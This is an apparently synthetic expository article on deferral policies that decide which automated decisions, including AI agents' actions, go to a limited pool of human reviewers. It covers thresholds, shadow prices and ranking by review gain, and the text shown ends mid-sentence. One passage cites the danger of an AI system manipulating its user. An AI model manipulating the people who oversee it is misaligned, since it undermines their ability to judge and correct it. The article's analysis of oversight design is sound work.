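# Deferral policies under a fixed budget of human review

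## What a deferral policy decides when reviewers are few

A deferral policy is a rule for dividing decisions between an automated system and the people who supervise it. Banks use such rules to choose which card payments a fraud analyst will check, and social platforms use them to choose which posts moderators will check. Companies that run AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools) need them to decide when an agent must stop and ask a person. In each case the system makes far more decisions than people can review, so whoever writes the policy is mostly choosing which decisions will go unreviewed.

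Deferral has several names in the literature. Statisticians write about classifiers with a "reject option", and computer scientists write about "learning to defer". Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, prefers "escalation policies", criteria for when an agent should pause for human input and when it should go ahead.

For example, an online shop might use software to pay or refuse most refund claims and pass a few to a clerk, who then makes the decision. Passing a claim to the clerk is called *deferral*. If 20 claims in 1,000 go to the clerk, the *deferral rate* is 2%, and the *coverage*, the share that the software decides without human review, is 98%. The clerk's *review budget* is two hours a day, enough for 20 claims at six minutes each. The *default action* is what happens to a claim that no human reviews. The software can pay it, refuse it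 or leave it pending. The shop loses money to cheats if it pays by default and loses honest customers if it refuses.

Some claims depend on facts, such as whether the parcel arrived, which the courier's records may answer. Others depend on a *value question*, such as whether a customer who missed the return deadline because of a funeral should get the money anyway. The clerk can know everything about that case and still have to decide what the shop should do.

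Value questions also make it harder to say what a review achieves. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) assume that a human reviewer sees the true harm of a post. This simplification is workable where there is a fact to see, but less so where reviewers differ over what is acceptable. Judgments of risk, for example, depend partly on how much risk a reviewer is willing to accept, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among reviewers on the risk of 125 actions by coding agents (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

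### A price per review, or a pool of hours

Much of the theory puts a fixed price on each deferral. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, trace the idea from C. K. Chow's work of 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer. The simplest version defers whatever the model is least sure of. Madras and colleagues, who introduced learning to defer in 2018, objected that the human may be just as lost on those cases. A reviewer's time could do more good on a case where the model is fairly confident and the human is better still. Their method chooses the deferrals that minimise a sum over all cases:

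$$\sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,L_M(i) + s_i\,\big(L_H(i)+\gamma\big)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if case $i$ goes to a human and 0 if it stays with the model, $L_M(i)$ and $L_H(i)$ are the losses from the model's decision and the human's, and $\gamma$ is a constant penalty for each deferral. The *gain from review* is the model's expected loss minus the human's. The best rule is to defer a case whenever its gain from review exceeds $\gamma$.

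This rule treats each case separately. That suits a firm that buys reviews one at a time on an online labour market such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where more money brings more reviewers, but it works badly for a salaried team. Suppose the shop sets $\gamma$ so that about 20 claims clear it on a normal day. If a courier then loses a van and 100 claims clear it, the clerk has ten hours of work to do in two. On a quiet day only six do, and most of the clerk's time is wasted.

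With a pool of hours, the penalty disappears from the sum and a constraint takes its place:

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,L_M(i) + s_i\,L_H(i)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_i \le B$$

where $B$ is the number of reviews the budget allows. Now the cases compete. A claim that would have reached the clerk on Monday may miss out on Tuesday, although nothing about the claim is different, because Tuesday brought worse ones. (The best rule is again a threshold on the gain from review, but the budget now sets its height.) *Oversight Has a Capacity* illustrates the competition with two guards for the same coding agent, one of which escalates five actions a day to its reviewer and the other five hundred. At six minutes each, the first asks for half an hour of work and the second for fifty hours. The second guard's routine escalations use up the attention that a dangerous action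 would need.

The budget can take three forms, and a policy that stays within one may exceed another. The simplest is a total for a period, such as a number of hours a day or cases a week, which reviewers can work through in any order. This total doesn't account for when cases arrive. Lykouris and Weng instead treat capacity as a rate of service. In their model, posts wait in a queue and go to review one at a time, and the chance of finishing a review within the current time period is $\mu_k N(t)$. Here $N(t)$ is the reviewing capacity at time $t$, and $\mu_k$ is the speed at which one reviewer handles posts of type $k$, since a text may take less time than a video. A platform can have enough reviewer hours for the month and still fall behind on a busy evening, when posts arrive faster than reviewers can clear them.

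A limit on each reviewer's workload also changes who should get which cases. Leitão and colleagues imagine a fraud analyst who is better than the rest of the team at everything. Standard learning to defer would send that analyst every case. If the analyst can review only a limited number a day, it makes sense to assign them the hardest cases, which their colleagues would be most likely to get wrong. In 2022, Leitão and colleagues called capacity management a blind spot of the field. Two years later, Lykouris and Weng still knew of no earlier work on learning to defer that took limited capacity into account.

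### How many decisions, how many people

Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023, which were 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is 4 million posts a month per reviewer. A reviewer who worked 160 hours a month and spent one minute on each post would review 9,600, or roughly one in 400. Most posts are harmless and don't need review, so this ratio overstates how much necessary review goes undone. But under any policy, people can review only a small fraction of all posts.

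Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the combined output of Facebook and Instagram at "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content a quarter. Some review teams have shrunk. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the European Union in October 2024 and 3,738 in its August 2026 disclosure. TikTok has 189 million monthly users there, or about 50,000 per moderator. It removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and automated systems made 94.1% of those removals without human review.

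Meta has also been shifting content review to AI. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, AI tools handled half of the company's review tasks by June, and Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which also draws on the Financial Times, limits the 90% figure to certain types of content. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that by November Meta employees were describing "skeleton teams" to the Guardian, some with half their former staff. The employees said the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems found 10% more violations than humans and made 13% fewer mistakes when enforcing against violating content.

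Both accounts can be true, since Meta's figure is an average. But if that average holds across the cases a platform might defer, sending a random one of them to a person makes the outcome slightly worse. Review then helps only if the policy finds the cases where people still do better, so choosing cases well matters more when the automated system is good.

Automation also varies widely by kind of decision. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 23.8 million removals of ordinary (non-advertising) content in the EU between January and June 2025, of which 19.3 million, or 81%, were automated. The share was 99% for spam, 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement. Part of the difference may come from how cases arrive, because the target of bullying can report it and spam has no particular victim. Still, the pattern is roughly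 what one would expect if people keep the categories that require judgment about what others should have to tolerate. These figures cover only removals. Decisions to leave a post up are far more numerous and hardly ever involve a person, so the automated share of all decisions must be well above 81%.

Initial decisions are also sometimes wrong. Users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own channels since the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gave them the right to do so. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of these decisions, or about 50 million. The 30% is not an estimate of the overall error rate, because people appeal when they believe a platform has wronged them.

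The ratio of decisions to people was lower for AI agents at the start of 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, and found signs of a human in the loop for 73% of them. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic attributes this difference partly to the impracticality of approving every step as the steps multiply. New users of its coding agent let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while long-standing users did so in over 40%.

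*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises Anthropic's study of its own workforce. By August, people had become the bottleneck. The agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, and reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half the working week. Interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time idle until someone replied. The default action here is to wait, and its drawback is this idle time. The requests also arrive with nothing to distinguish the urgent from the trivial, and one engineer compared the work to minding a child who sounds as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger.

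### The cautious system that asks

Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, encountered this difficulty before such agents existed. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, a website that collected explanations of alignment ideas, describes an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited orders instead of pursuing long-term goals of its own. One advantage of this design is that the system can query its user before and during a task. For this to work, the system must recognise when a situation is ambiguous and have some way of "prioritizing what to query". Arbital lists this prioritization among the standard difficulties, along with the danger that the system will manipulate the user.

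In the comments beneath the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system that involves a human in every medium- or long-term decision will soon be impractical. He added that the human's workload grows further because, to decide well, the human may have to consult other AI systems, which themselves need human decisions. He preferred a system that predicts the human's instruction and consults the human only with small probability. In his view, human involvement is needed only where people have abilities that the AI lacks, so a strictly superhuman system would not need it.

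Eliezer Yudkowsky, the main writer of Arbital's alignment pages, agreed with Christiano about the abilities of early systems. For later systems, he gave another reason to keep people involved, which is that a system could be superhuman at answering well-specified questions and still not aim at what people would prefer, because competence alone does not determine what to value. If Christiano is right, the need for review shrinks as systems improve, whereas Yudkowsky's view implies that it shrinks only for questions of fact and that reviewers will still have to spend time on questions of value, however capable the system becomes.

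### A running example: 200 reviews for 100,000 decisions

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and its operator has 20 reviewer-hours a day. If each review takes six minutes, reviewers can check 200 decisions a day, for a deferral rate of 0.2% and a coverage of 99.8%. One more reviewer-hour would add ten reviews and lower coverage by 0.01 percentage points. Reviewing every decision would take 10,000 hours a day, or 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts.

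All three forms of budget apply. The total is 200 reviews. If four people work five hours each, each can review at most 50 cases, and the team can review 40 an hour while all four are working. Decisions may come in around the clock, at a little over 4,000 an hour. If the four work the same shift, most of the day's difficult cases will arrive when nobody is there to review them.

Even a rule that defers a small share of actions can exceed this budget. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An operator might well want a person to review every such action. At the same rate, the system here would produce 800 of them a day, four times what the reviewers can handle, which would leave no time for reversible decisions that matter more. The operator has to rank all 100,000 daily decisions for review and decide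 what the system does with the at least 600 apparently irreversible actions that no one will check.

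## Turning a fixed number of reviews into a threshold

An operator with 200 reviews for 100,000 decisions needs a cut-off. Cases above it go to a reviewer, and the rest stay with the system. Chow's rule sets the cut-off from a fixed penalty per review, and the solution for a fixed number of reviews has almost the same form.

### Chow's rule

Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss if the system decides case $x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the cost of deferring it. Each case adds one of these two amounts to the total. If the operator can defer as many cases as it likes, the choice in one case has no effect on any other, and the total is lowest when the operator picks the smaller amount every time:

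$$\text{defer } x \text{ if } r(x) > \varepsilon, \qquad \text{keep } x \text{ if } r(x) < \varepsilon$$

If the two are equal, either choice will do.

If any mistake on a yes-or-no question costs 1, $r(x)$ is the probability that the system's answer is wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a deferral cost of 0.2. The system answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and defers in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes", so the system only needs to determine which side of each threshold a case falls on.

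Some mistakes are usually worse than others, so the threshold depends on which mistake the system might be making. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, study a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. Their main scenario assigns a loss of 1 to a review, 3 to a false alarm and 100 to a missed warm day. If the reviewer is always right, Chow's rule is to defer when the chance of a mistake times its loss exceeds the loss from a review. The operator should therefore defer a prediction of "safe" when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" when that chance is above 33%.

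Chow's $\varepsilon$ is the total penalty for deferring, including for any mistake the human makes. Splitting it into the human's expected loss and a fixed penalty $\gamma$ gives the learning-to-defer rule of Madras and colleagues. Under both rules, the penalty determines the number of reviews. Chow's rule deferred 31% of the 1,208 days that Yu and colleagues used for testing. An agency with staff to check only 5% would have to raise the penalty until the rule deferred no more than that.

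### Three problems with one form of solution

A price for deferral can be hard to name. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, mention the difficulty that mistakes and deferrals may come in different units. A moderator's time has a wage, for instance, while the harm done by a cruel post has no obvious price. The operator can fix some other quantity instead, and Franc and colleagues compare three versions of the problem:

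- **Cost-based.** Each deferral costs $\varepsilon$, and the operator minimises the total expected loss. This is Chow's version.
- **Target risk.** The average loss on the cases the system decides must not exceed a target $\lambda$, and the operator maximises coverage.
- **Target coverage.** The system must decide at least a share $\omega$ of the cases, and the operator minimises the average loss on those.

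A fixed number of reviews corresponds to a target coverage $\omega$, the share of decisions made without review. With 200 reviews for 100,000 decisions, $\omega$ is 0.998. Franc and colleagues knew of no earlier formal definition of the target-coverage version of the problem. It seemed to them as useful in practice as the target-risk version, which Pietraszek had proposed in 2005.

They proved that all three have solutions of the same form. The system gives its best answer in every case it keeps, and it keeps case $x$ with probability

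$$c(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x) < \alpha \\ \nu & \text{if } r(x) = \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } r(x) > \alpha \end{cases}$$

The three versions differ only in how they determine the threshold $\alpha$ and the probability $\nu$.

For target coverage, swapping cases shows why a threshold is optimal. Suppose a policy keeps a case with an expected loss of 0.3 and defers one with an expected loss of 0.1. Swapping them lowers the average loss without changing coverage, so the policy was not optimal. An optimal policy must therefore keep the cases with the lowest expected loss, which is what a threshold does. It also need not exceed a coverage of $\omega$, because any further case would have an expected loss at least as high as those already kept.

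For target risk, the average loss on the kept cases is at or below $\lambda$ exactly when the sum of $r(x) - \lambda$ over those cases is at or below zero. Cases with an expected loss below $\lambda$ add slack, and cases above it use slack. To keep as many cases as possible, the system keeps all those below $\lambda$, then uses the slack on the least risky of the rest. Suppose 900 cases have a 1% chance of error, 100 have a 10% chance, and the target is 1.5%. The 900 safer cases add 450 percentage points of slack (900 times 0.5). Each riskier case uses 8.5, so the system can keep about 53 of them. The threshold is therefore 10%, far above the 1.5% target for the average.

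No threshold can separate those 53 cases from the other 47, since all 100 carry the same risk. This is why the solution has a probability in it. The system keeps each of the tied cases with probability 0.53. Under target coverage, $\nu$ is the room left below $\omega$ divided by the size of the tied group:

$$\nu = \frac{\omega - \Pr(r(x) < \alpha)}{\Pr(r(x) = \alpha)}$$

If expected losses vary smoothly, exact ties have probability zero, so the system doesn't need to randomise. Under Chow's rule, ties don't matter even when they are common, because both choices have the same expected loss.

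Randomising also makes the best policy much easier to find. Without it, a policy must treat identical cases alike, so it defers either all of a tied group or none of it. If the most valuable remaining group is too large for the budget, a smaller and less valuable one may still fit. Finding the best combination of groups is then a form of the knapsack problem, in which items must be chosen to fit under a weight limit. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) proves that finding the best non-random policy under a limit on expert reviews is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly. If the policy can split a group at random, only a single threshold has to be found, which is easy because raising the threshold never raises the deferral rate.

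A fixed budget has another practical advantage over a price. Franc and colleagues show that any score that ranks cases correctly by expected loss is enough to build the best policy, even if its values mean nothing in themselves. An operator who defers at a stated price also needs the values to be right, at least near the threshold. Yu and colleagues had this problem with a risk estimator they built from six signals of uncertainty. It ranked the model's errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did. But with the threshold for "safe" predictions at 1%, and only 1,195 examples to learn from, it deferred 44% of days, compared with 31% for Chow's rule, and cost 0.567 a day, compared with 0.416. Under a fixed quota of reviews, an estimator that overstates every risk by the same factor would defer the same cases as an accurate one.

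The result of Franc and colleagues covers only part of what a deferral policy needs, because their average loss leaves out the cases that the system passes on. How well the reviewer decides those cases doesn't affect the loss. An operator using their target-coverage version therefore has no reason to leave any deferrals unused, and always defers the cases where the system does worst.

### Adding the human

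Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, count the human's losses too. Write $g(x)$ for the gain from review, and suppose that the operator can defer at most a share $b$ of all cases. Theorem 3 of their paper states that, for any fixed model, the best policy is

$$\text{defer } x \text{ if and only if } g(x) > t, \quad \text{where} \quad t = \underset{\tau \ge 0}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\tau b + \max(g(x) - \tau,\, 0)\big]$$

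The first step of the proof is to write the total loss as the loss if the system decided every case, minus the gains from deferred cases. Only the gains depend on the policy, so the operator minimizes the loss by maximizing the total gain within the budget.

Replacing the budget with a penalty $\tau \ge 0$ for each deferral allows each case to be decided separately, as in Chow's rule. A case is then worth deferring exactly when its gain $g(x)$ exceeds $\tau$. If the operator can review a share $b$ of cases, no policy within that budget can have an average gain above $b\tau + \mathbb{E}[\max(g(x)-\tau, 0)]$, and some policy reaches the lowest value of this limit. As $\tau$ rises, the first term grows at the rate $b$, while the second shrinks at a rate equal to the share of cases with gains above $\tau$. The limit is therefore lowest when that share equals $b$.

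Economists call a charge like this, which nobody actually pays, a *shadow price*. Here it is the loss that one more review would avoid when the budgeted reviews already go to the cases where they help most. An operator with no budget limit and a cost of $\gamma = t$ per review would choose the same cases, apart from ties. Charusaie and Samadi extend the idea to several limits at once, each with its own multiplier. For example, if the operator must also keep approval rates similar across two demographic groups, the rule for deferring a person's case depends on that person's group as well.

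The human's loss in $g(x)$ is the average loss of the reviewers who might get the case, not the loss of their average opinion. Suppose the right refund is £50, and one clerk would pay £40 and another £60. Their average is right, but whichever clerk gets the claim will be wrong by £10. Okati and colleagues prove that, under squared-error loss, a policy built on the average opinion underestimates human losses wherever reviewers disagree. Such a policy would therefore defer too readily on contested questions, which include many value questions.

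The restriction to a fixed model also matters, because a model that will defer its hardest cases can specialise in the rest. In a toy problem with 72 data points, Okati and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.0053 with no deferral and 0.0020 with the best deferral policy for the same model. Retraining the model for the cases it would keep reduced the loss to 0.0009. That experiment set no limit on deferrals. A system that defers 0.2% of cases has much less to gain from specialising, since it must still handle almost everything.

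### Why the shadow price is never negative

The theorem restricts $\tau$ to zero or above because the operator doesn't have to use the whole budget. If the gain from review is positive in fewer cases than the budget allows, the operator defers exactly those cases, and the shadow price is zero. With a negative threshold, the operator would use spare reviews on cases that people decide worse than the system does.

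Yu and colleagues show that deferring a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on that set than the model is. For one set of deferred days they calculated a break-even accuracy of 93.05%, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the results worse. In their test, review began to help when the reviewer's accuracy was between 90% and 95%. Okati and colleagues trained models on about 25,000 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and on 10,000 images of galaxies. Of the deferral limits they tried, 80% gave the fewest errors for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies, and higher limits did not help.

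Such saturation is less likely at a deferral rate of 0.2%, but it is possible if the system is better than its reviewers almost everywhere. Meta's figures suggest that its moderation systems do better than its reviewers on average. The leftover hours can still go to audits, which are useful even when the reviewer wouldn't improve the decision, because their purpose is to measure the system's errors.

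### The best 200 reviews

In the running example, suppose the operator knows the gain from review in each of the day's 100,000 decisions, and measures it in points of avoided loss. (Estimating these gains is the hard part in practice, and depends on how the operator ranks cases.) Most decisions are routine and a few matter a great deal:

| Number of cases | Gain from each review | Total gain available |
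|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 points | 5,000 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 5,000 points |
| 98,900 | 0.05 points | 4,945 points |
| **100,000** | | **14,945 points** |

The best use of 200 reviews is to take all 100 of the 50-point cases and any 100 of the 5-point cases. This recovers 5,500 points, or 37% of the total, by reviewing 0.2% of the decisions. Reviewing 200 cases at random would recover about 30 points. The best selection therefore recovers more than 180 times as many points with the same staff and hours.

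The shadow price is 5 points, since the 201st review would go to another 5-point case. The formula from Okati and colleagues gives the same answer. With daily totals in place of averages, the expression to minimise is $10{,}000 - 900\tau$ for charges $\tau$ between 0.05 and 5 points, and $5{,}000 + 100\tau$ for charges between 5 and 50 points. The minimum is at a charge of 5 points, where both expressions equal 5,500, the gain from the best 200 reviews.

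But their rule, as stated, defers only cases whose gain is strictly above the threshold, so it would send the 100 cases worth 50 points to review and leave half the budget unused. The operator has to fill the other 100 places from the 1,000 tied cases by giving each a one-in-ten chance of review. In the formula from Franc and colleagues, the probability that the system keeps a tied case is then $\nu = 0.9$.

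No penalty per review would produce exactly 200 reviews here. With a penalty of 1 point, Chow's rule would call for 1,100 reviews, which would take 110 hours at six minutes each. The number would still be 1,100 at 4.99 points, but it would drop to 100 at 5.01. If an operator tried to control the workload by adjusting the penalty, the workload would jump between 10 hours and 110.

The shadow price also changes with each day's cases. If 300 of tomorrow's cases would gain 50 points each from review, the shadow price rises to 50, and an operator who kept today's threshold would overrun the budget. The right threshold can also change within a day as cases pile up, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of a deferral depend on the state of the queue.

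### Whether to hire

The wages of a salaried team are already spent, so they shouldn't affect which cases the team reviews today. They matter when the operator decides how large the team should be, and the operator should then compare them with the shadow price. One more reviewer-hour allows ten more reviews, which would recover 50 points at the current shadow price of 5 points per review. If the wages for one review are equivalent to 1 point, the wages for the hour are equivalent to 10, and the operator should hire because the extra reviews would recover more than that.

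How far to expand the review budget depends on how quickly the shadow price falls. Yu and colleagues prove that the price never rises as the budget grows, provided that the gain from reviewing one case doesn't depend on which others are reviewed. Each extra review goes to the best case left, so it can't be worth more than the one before. In the running example, the price stays at 5 points until the 5-point cases run out, at 1,100 reviews or 110 hours a day. Going from 20 hours to 110 costs 900 points and recovers another 4,500. With five-hour shifts, the team would grow from four people to 22. The next hour would recover half a point and still cost 10. Recovering the remaining 4,945 points, about a third of the original total, would take 9,890 reviewer-hours a day, so it isn't worth doing.

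Cutting reviewers affects recovery differently from hiring them. Halving the present team would lose 100 reviews of 5-point cases, or 500 points a day, which is 9% of what the team recovers. Dismissing the other half would lose the remaining 5,000 points a day. A manager who saw how small the first loss was might expect the second to be just as small.

The total gain available is a poor guide to hiring. The following table keeps the total at 14,945 points and changes only how the gains are spread across cases:

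| Spread of the gains | Best 200 reviews recover | Shadow price | Reviews worth buying at 1 point each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all 100,000 cases | 30 points | 0.15 points | 0 |
| As in the running example | 5,500 points | 5 points | 1,100 |
| Equal in 100 cases, none elsewhere | 14,945 points | 0 | 100 |

If the gains are spread evenly across cases, no review is worth its cost, and the operator would do better to improve the system. If all the gains are in 100 cases, the operator needs only half of the present team's hours. The operator should hire more reviewers only in the running example, because many cases there are still worth reviewing after the budget runs out.

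To decide whether to hire more reviewers, the operator must compare harm with wages, so it needs to know how many pounds a point of harm is worth. It can use a fixed budget of 200 reviews well without this rate, although it must still weigh one kind of harm against another to rank the cases. For factual errors such as paying a false refund claim, the operator may be able to get the rate from its accounts, but for value questions, setting the rate is itself a judgment about what matters, and the size of the team depends on it.

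### Measuring a system that defers 0.2%

Researchers usually compare selective systems (those that may decline to answer) with a risk-coverage curve. They sort the cases by the system's confidence, let it decide only the most confident share, and plot the average loss on those cases against the size of that share, called coverage. The area under the curve, or AURC, summarizes the curve in one number. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call it the most common measure that takes all thresholds into account.

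Franc and colleagues interpret the AURC as the average loss when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random between 0 and 100%. This average isn't useful to an operator at 99.8% coverage, because nearly all of it describes systems that defer far more cases. Half its weight falls on coverages below 50%, where people would decide most of the cases.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, make it possible to say how little the relevant cases count. They show that the AURC is a weighted average of the losses on all cases:

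$$\text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln(1 - G(x))\ \ell(x)\big]$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the system's loss on case $x$, and $G(x)$ is the case's rank by confidence, from 0 for the least confident to 1 for the most. The weights average 1. The weight is at most 0.002 for the least confident 0.2% of cases, the ones a confidence-based policy would defer in the running example. It is 0.69 at the middle rank and 4.6 at the 99th percentile.

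Suppose a new confidence score moves an error from the 1st percentile to the 0.1th. The error now falls within the 200 cases that people review, so a reviewer can correct it. Its weight in the AURC drops by 0.009. If the score instead moves an error from the 99th percentile to the 50th, the weight drops by 3.9, over 400 times as much, but the operator gains nothing because nobody reviews the case either way. A researcher who chose between scores by AURC could easily pick the wrong one for this operator.

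Traub and colleagues also object that the AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. Their replacement, the AUGRC, averages the risk of undetected errors over all cases, including those that the system might defer, and so weights each error in proportion to its confidence rank. Using it changed the order of the methods compared on five of six datasets. The AUGRC corrects the excess weight on confident errors, but it still gives the least confident 0.2% of cases weights of no more than 0.002. They intend the measure for developing and comparing methods in general. For a system in use, they describe evaluation at a fixed working point, such as the risk at a given coverage.

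Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, take that approach to comment moderation. They assume that moderators are always right and can check a share $\alpha$ of comments (here a share, not the earlier threshold). The accuracy of the model and the moderators together is then

$$\text{team accuracy} = \text{model accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency}$$

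where review efficiency is the proportion of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. They tested eight values of $\alpha$ from 0.1% to 20%, with two ways of choosing comments. One sends moderators the comments that the model is least sure about, and the other sends those it rates most toxic. Choosing by uncertainty had the higher review efficiency when moderators could check few comments, but choosing by toxicity overtook it at higher shares. On comments from news sites, where toxic comments were rarer than in the Wikipedia discussions they also used, the crossover came at a lower share. So even the order of two policies can depend on the budget, and an average over budgets hides this.

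Their formula also shows why team accuracy is an insensitive measure at very low deferral rates. With $\alpha$ at 0.2%, perfect review efficiency would raise accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Review efficiency is easier to interpret, but it counts every error equally. If the system would have misjudged all 1,100 higher-gain cases in the running example, a policy that sent reviewers 200 of the 5-point cases would have a review efficiency of 100%, the same as the best policy, but would recover 1,000 points instead of 5,500.

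## Ranking cases by what a review would gain

The easiest way to rank cases for review is by the system's own uncertainty, and this is the right choice if reviewers never make mistakes. Under that assumption, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) concludes that the best use of a fixed budget is to review the cases to which the system gives probabilities nearest 0.5, whatever the distribution of those probabilities.

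Ranking cases by uncertainty ignores how often the reviewer would be wrong too, which was Madras and colleagues' objection. It also ignores how much harm a mistake would do and how long the review would take. These omissions don't matter if all three are the same in every case, but when the three vary by factors of ten or a hundred, the ranking can put the best case for review last.

### The score

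Suppose that any mistake in case $i$ costs the same amount $s_i$, called the *stakes*, and that the system and the human make one with probabilities $e_{M,i}$ and $e_{H,i}$. The gain from review is then $s_i(e_{M,i} - e_{H,i})$. (If some mistakes in a case are worse than others, as with the river temperatures, the operator has to work with the expected losses directly.)

When reviews differ in length, the budget is a number of minutes, and the shadow price is a price per minute. A case that takes $m_i$ minutes is worth deferring if its gain exceeds that price times $m_i$. The operator should therefore rank cases by

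$$\text{score}_i = \frac{s_i\,(e_{M,i} - e_{H,i})}{m_i}$$

and take them from the top until the minutes run out.

An online service might face three decisions. In case A, the system has to tag a blurry product photo. In case B, it is about to delete a customer's old records, which would be harmful if the customer still needs them. In case C, it faces a moral dilemma because a family has asked for the private messages of a relative who has died.

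| Case | Stakes | System's error | Human's error | Minutes | Gain from review | Score per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| B | 500 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| C | 100 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 60 | 5 | 0.08 |

A and C tie for first place when cases are ranked by uncertainty, and B comes last because the system is 98% sure of it. Yet B's score is the highest by a factor of ten. An hour of review would avoid 50 points of loss if spent on cases like B, 5 points if spent on one case like C, and 4 points if spent on ten like A.

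Ranking cases by the system's chance of error multiplied by the stakes is better than ranking them by uncertainty alone, but it still gives the wrong order. The expected loss if the system decides is 50 points in C, 10 in B and 0.5 in A, so C would go first. But a reviewer would avoid only a tenth of C's expected loss and would need an hour to do it.

Case B is one of the 5-point cases from the running example. At six minutes a review, the shadow price of 5 points per review is 0.83 points per minute, so B is exactly at the threshold. Reviewing C would avoid as much loss as reviewing B, but it would displace ten 5-point reviews. Both A and C should stay with the system.

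The same rule can be written as a limit on the system's confidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that review has the lower expected loss only if the system's probability of being right is below

$$1 - e_H - \frac{c}{s}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the review. With the shadow price as the cost, $c$ is 5 points for A and B and 50 points for C. The limit is then 98% for B and 5% for C. For A it is negative, which means that no level of uncertainty would justify a review. An operator with one confidence threshold for all three cases can't reproduce these limits.

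### How firm the order is

B's lead depends on a difference of one percentage point between two small error rates. If the reviewer were wrong in 1.9% of such cases instead of 1%, B's score would fall to 0.08, the same as C's. At 3%, deferring B would lose 5 points.

Differences this small are hard to measure. To reliably detect the difference between 2% and 1% (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power), the operator would need about 2,300 decisions by the system and another 2,300 by reviewers, all with known right answers. For A's difference between 50% and 10%, the operator would need only about 20 of each. High-stakes cases on which the system is nearly always right can therefore be both the most valuable to review and the hardest to score. Pooling similar cases helps, because one error rate for all deletions of records is easier to estimate than a separate rate for each. If the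 system's stated confidence is badly wrong, B may drop out of the ranking, and audits are needed to find mistakes the system makes with confidence.

Stakes are easier to estimate roughly. An operator who knows only that deleting records is hundreds of times worse than a wrong photo tag will still rank B far above A. At the error rates in the table, B outranks A whenever B's stakes are above 40.

### Filling the hours

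Choosing cases to fill a fixed number of hours is a knapsack problem in which each case's value is the gain from reviewing it and its weight is the minutes the review takes. If reviewers could do part of a case for a proportional part of the gain, taking cases in order of score would be the best policy, by the same swapping argument that justifies a threshold.

A reviewer can't decide two-thirds of a case, so the rule can fail near the end of the day. Suppose an hour is left and the two cases waiting are B and one that would take the full hour and gain 45 points. B has the higher score, 0.83 against 0.75, but a reviewer who starts with B gains only 5 points because there is no time left for the other case. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes ranking by value per unit of cost as a heuristic, and notes that an exact solution requires solving the knapsack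 problem with indivisible items. The shortfall is never larger than the gain from the first case that doesn't fit. With 1,200 minutes to fill and mostly short reviews, an operator can usually ignore it.

### The value of information

The gain from review is closely related to the *value of information* in decision theory, which is the expected loss of the best decision without a piece of evidence minus the expected loss of the best decision with it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that this value can't be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the evidence. This value is also an upper limit on the benefit, since people may use evidence badly.

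Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, apply the idea by treating the human's answer as evidence. They train one model to predict the right answer $y$ from the case $x$, another to predict the human's answer $h$, and a third to predict the right answer from both. The value of asking, in units of utility, is

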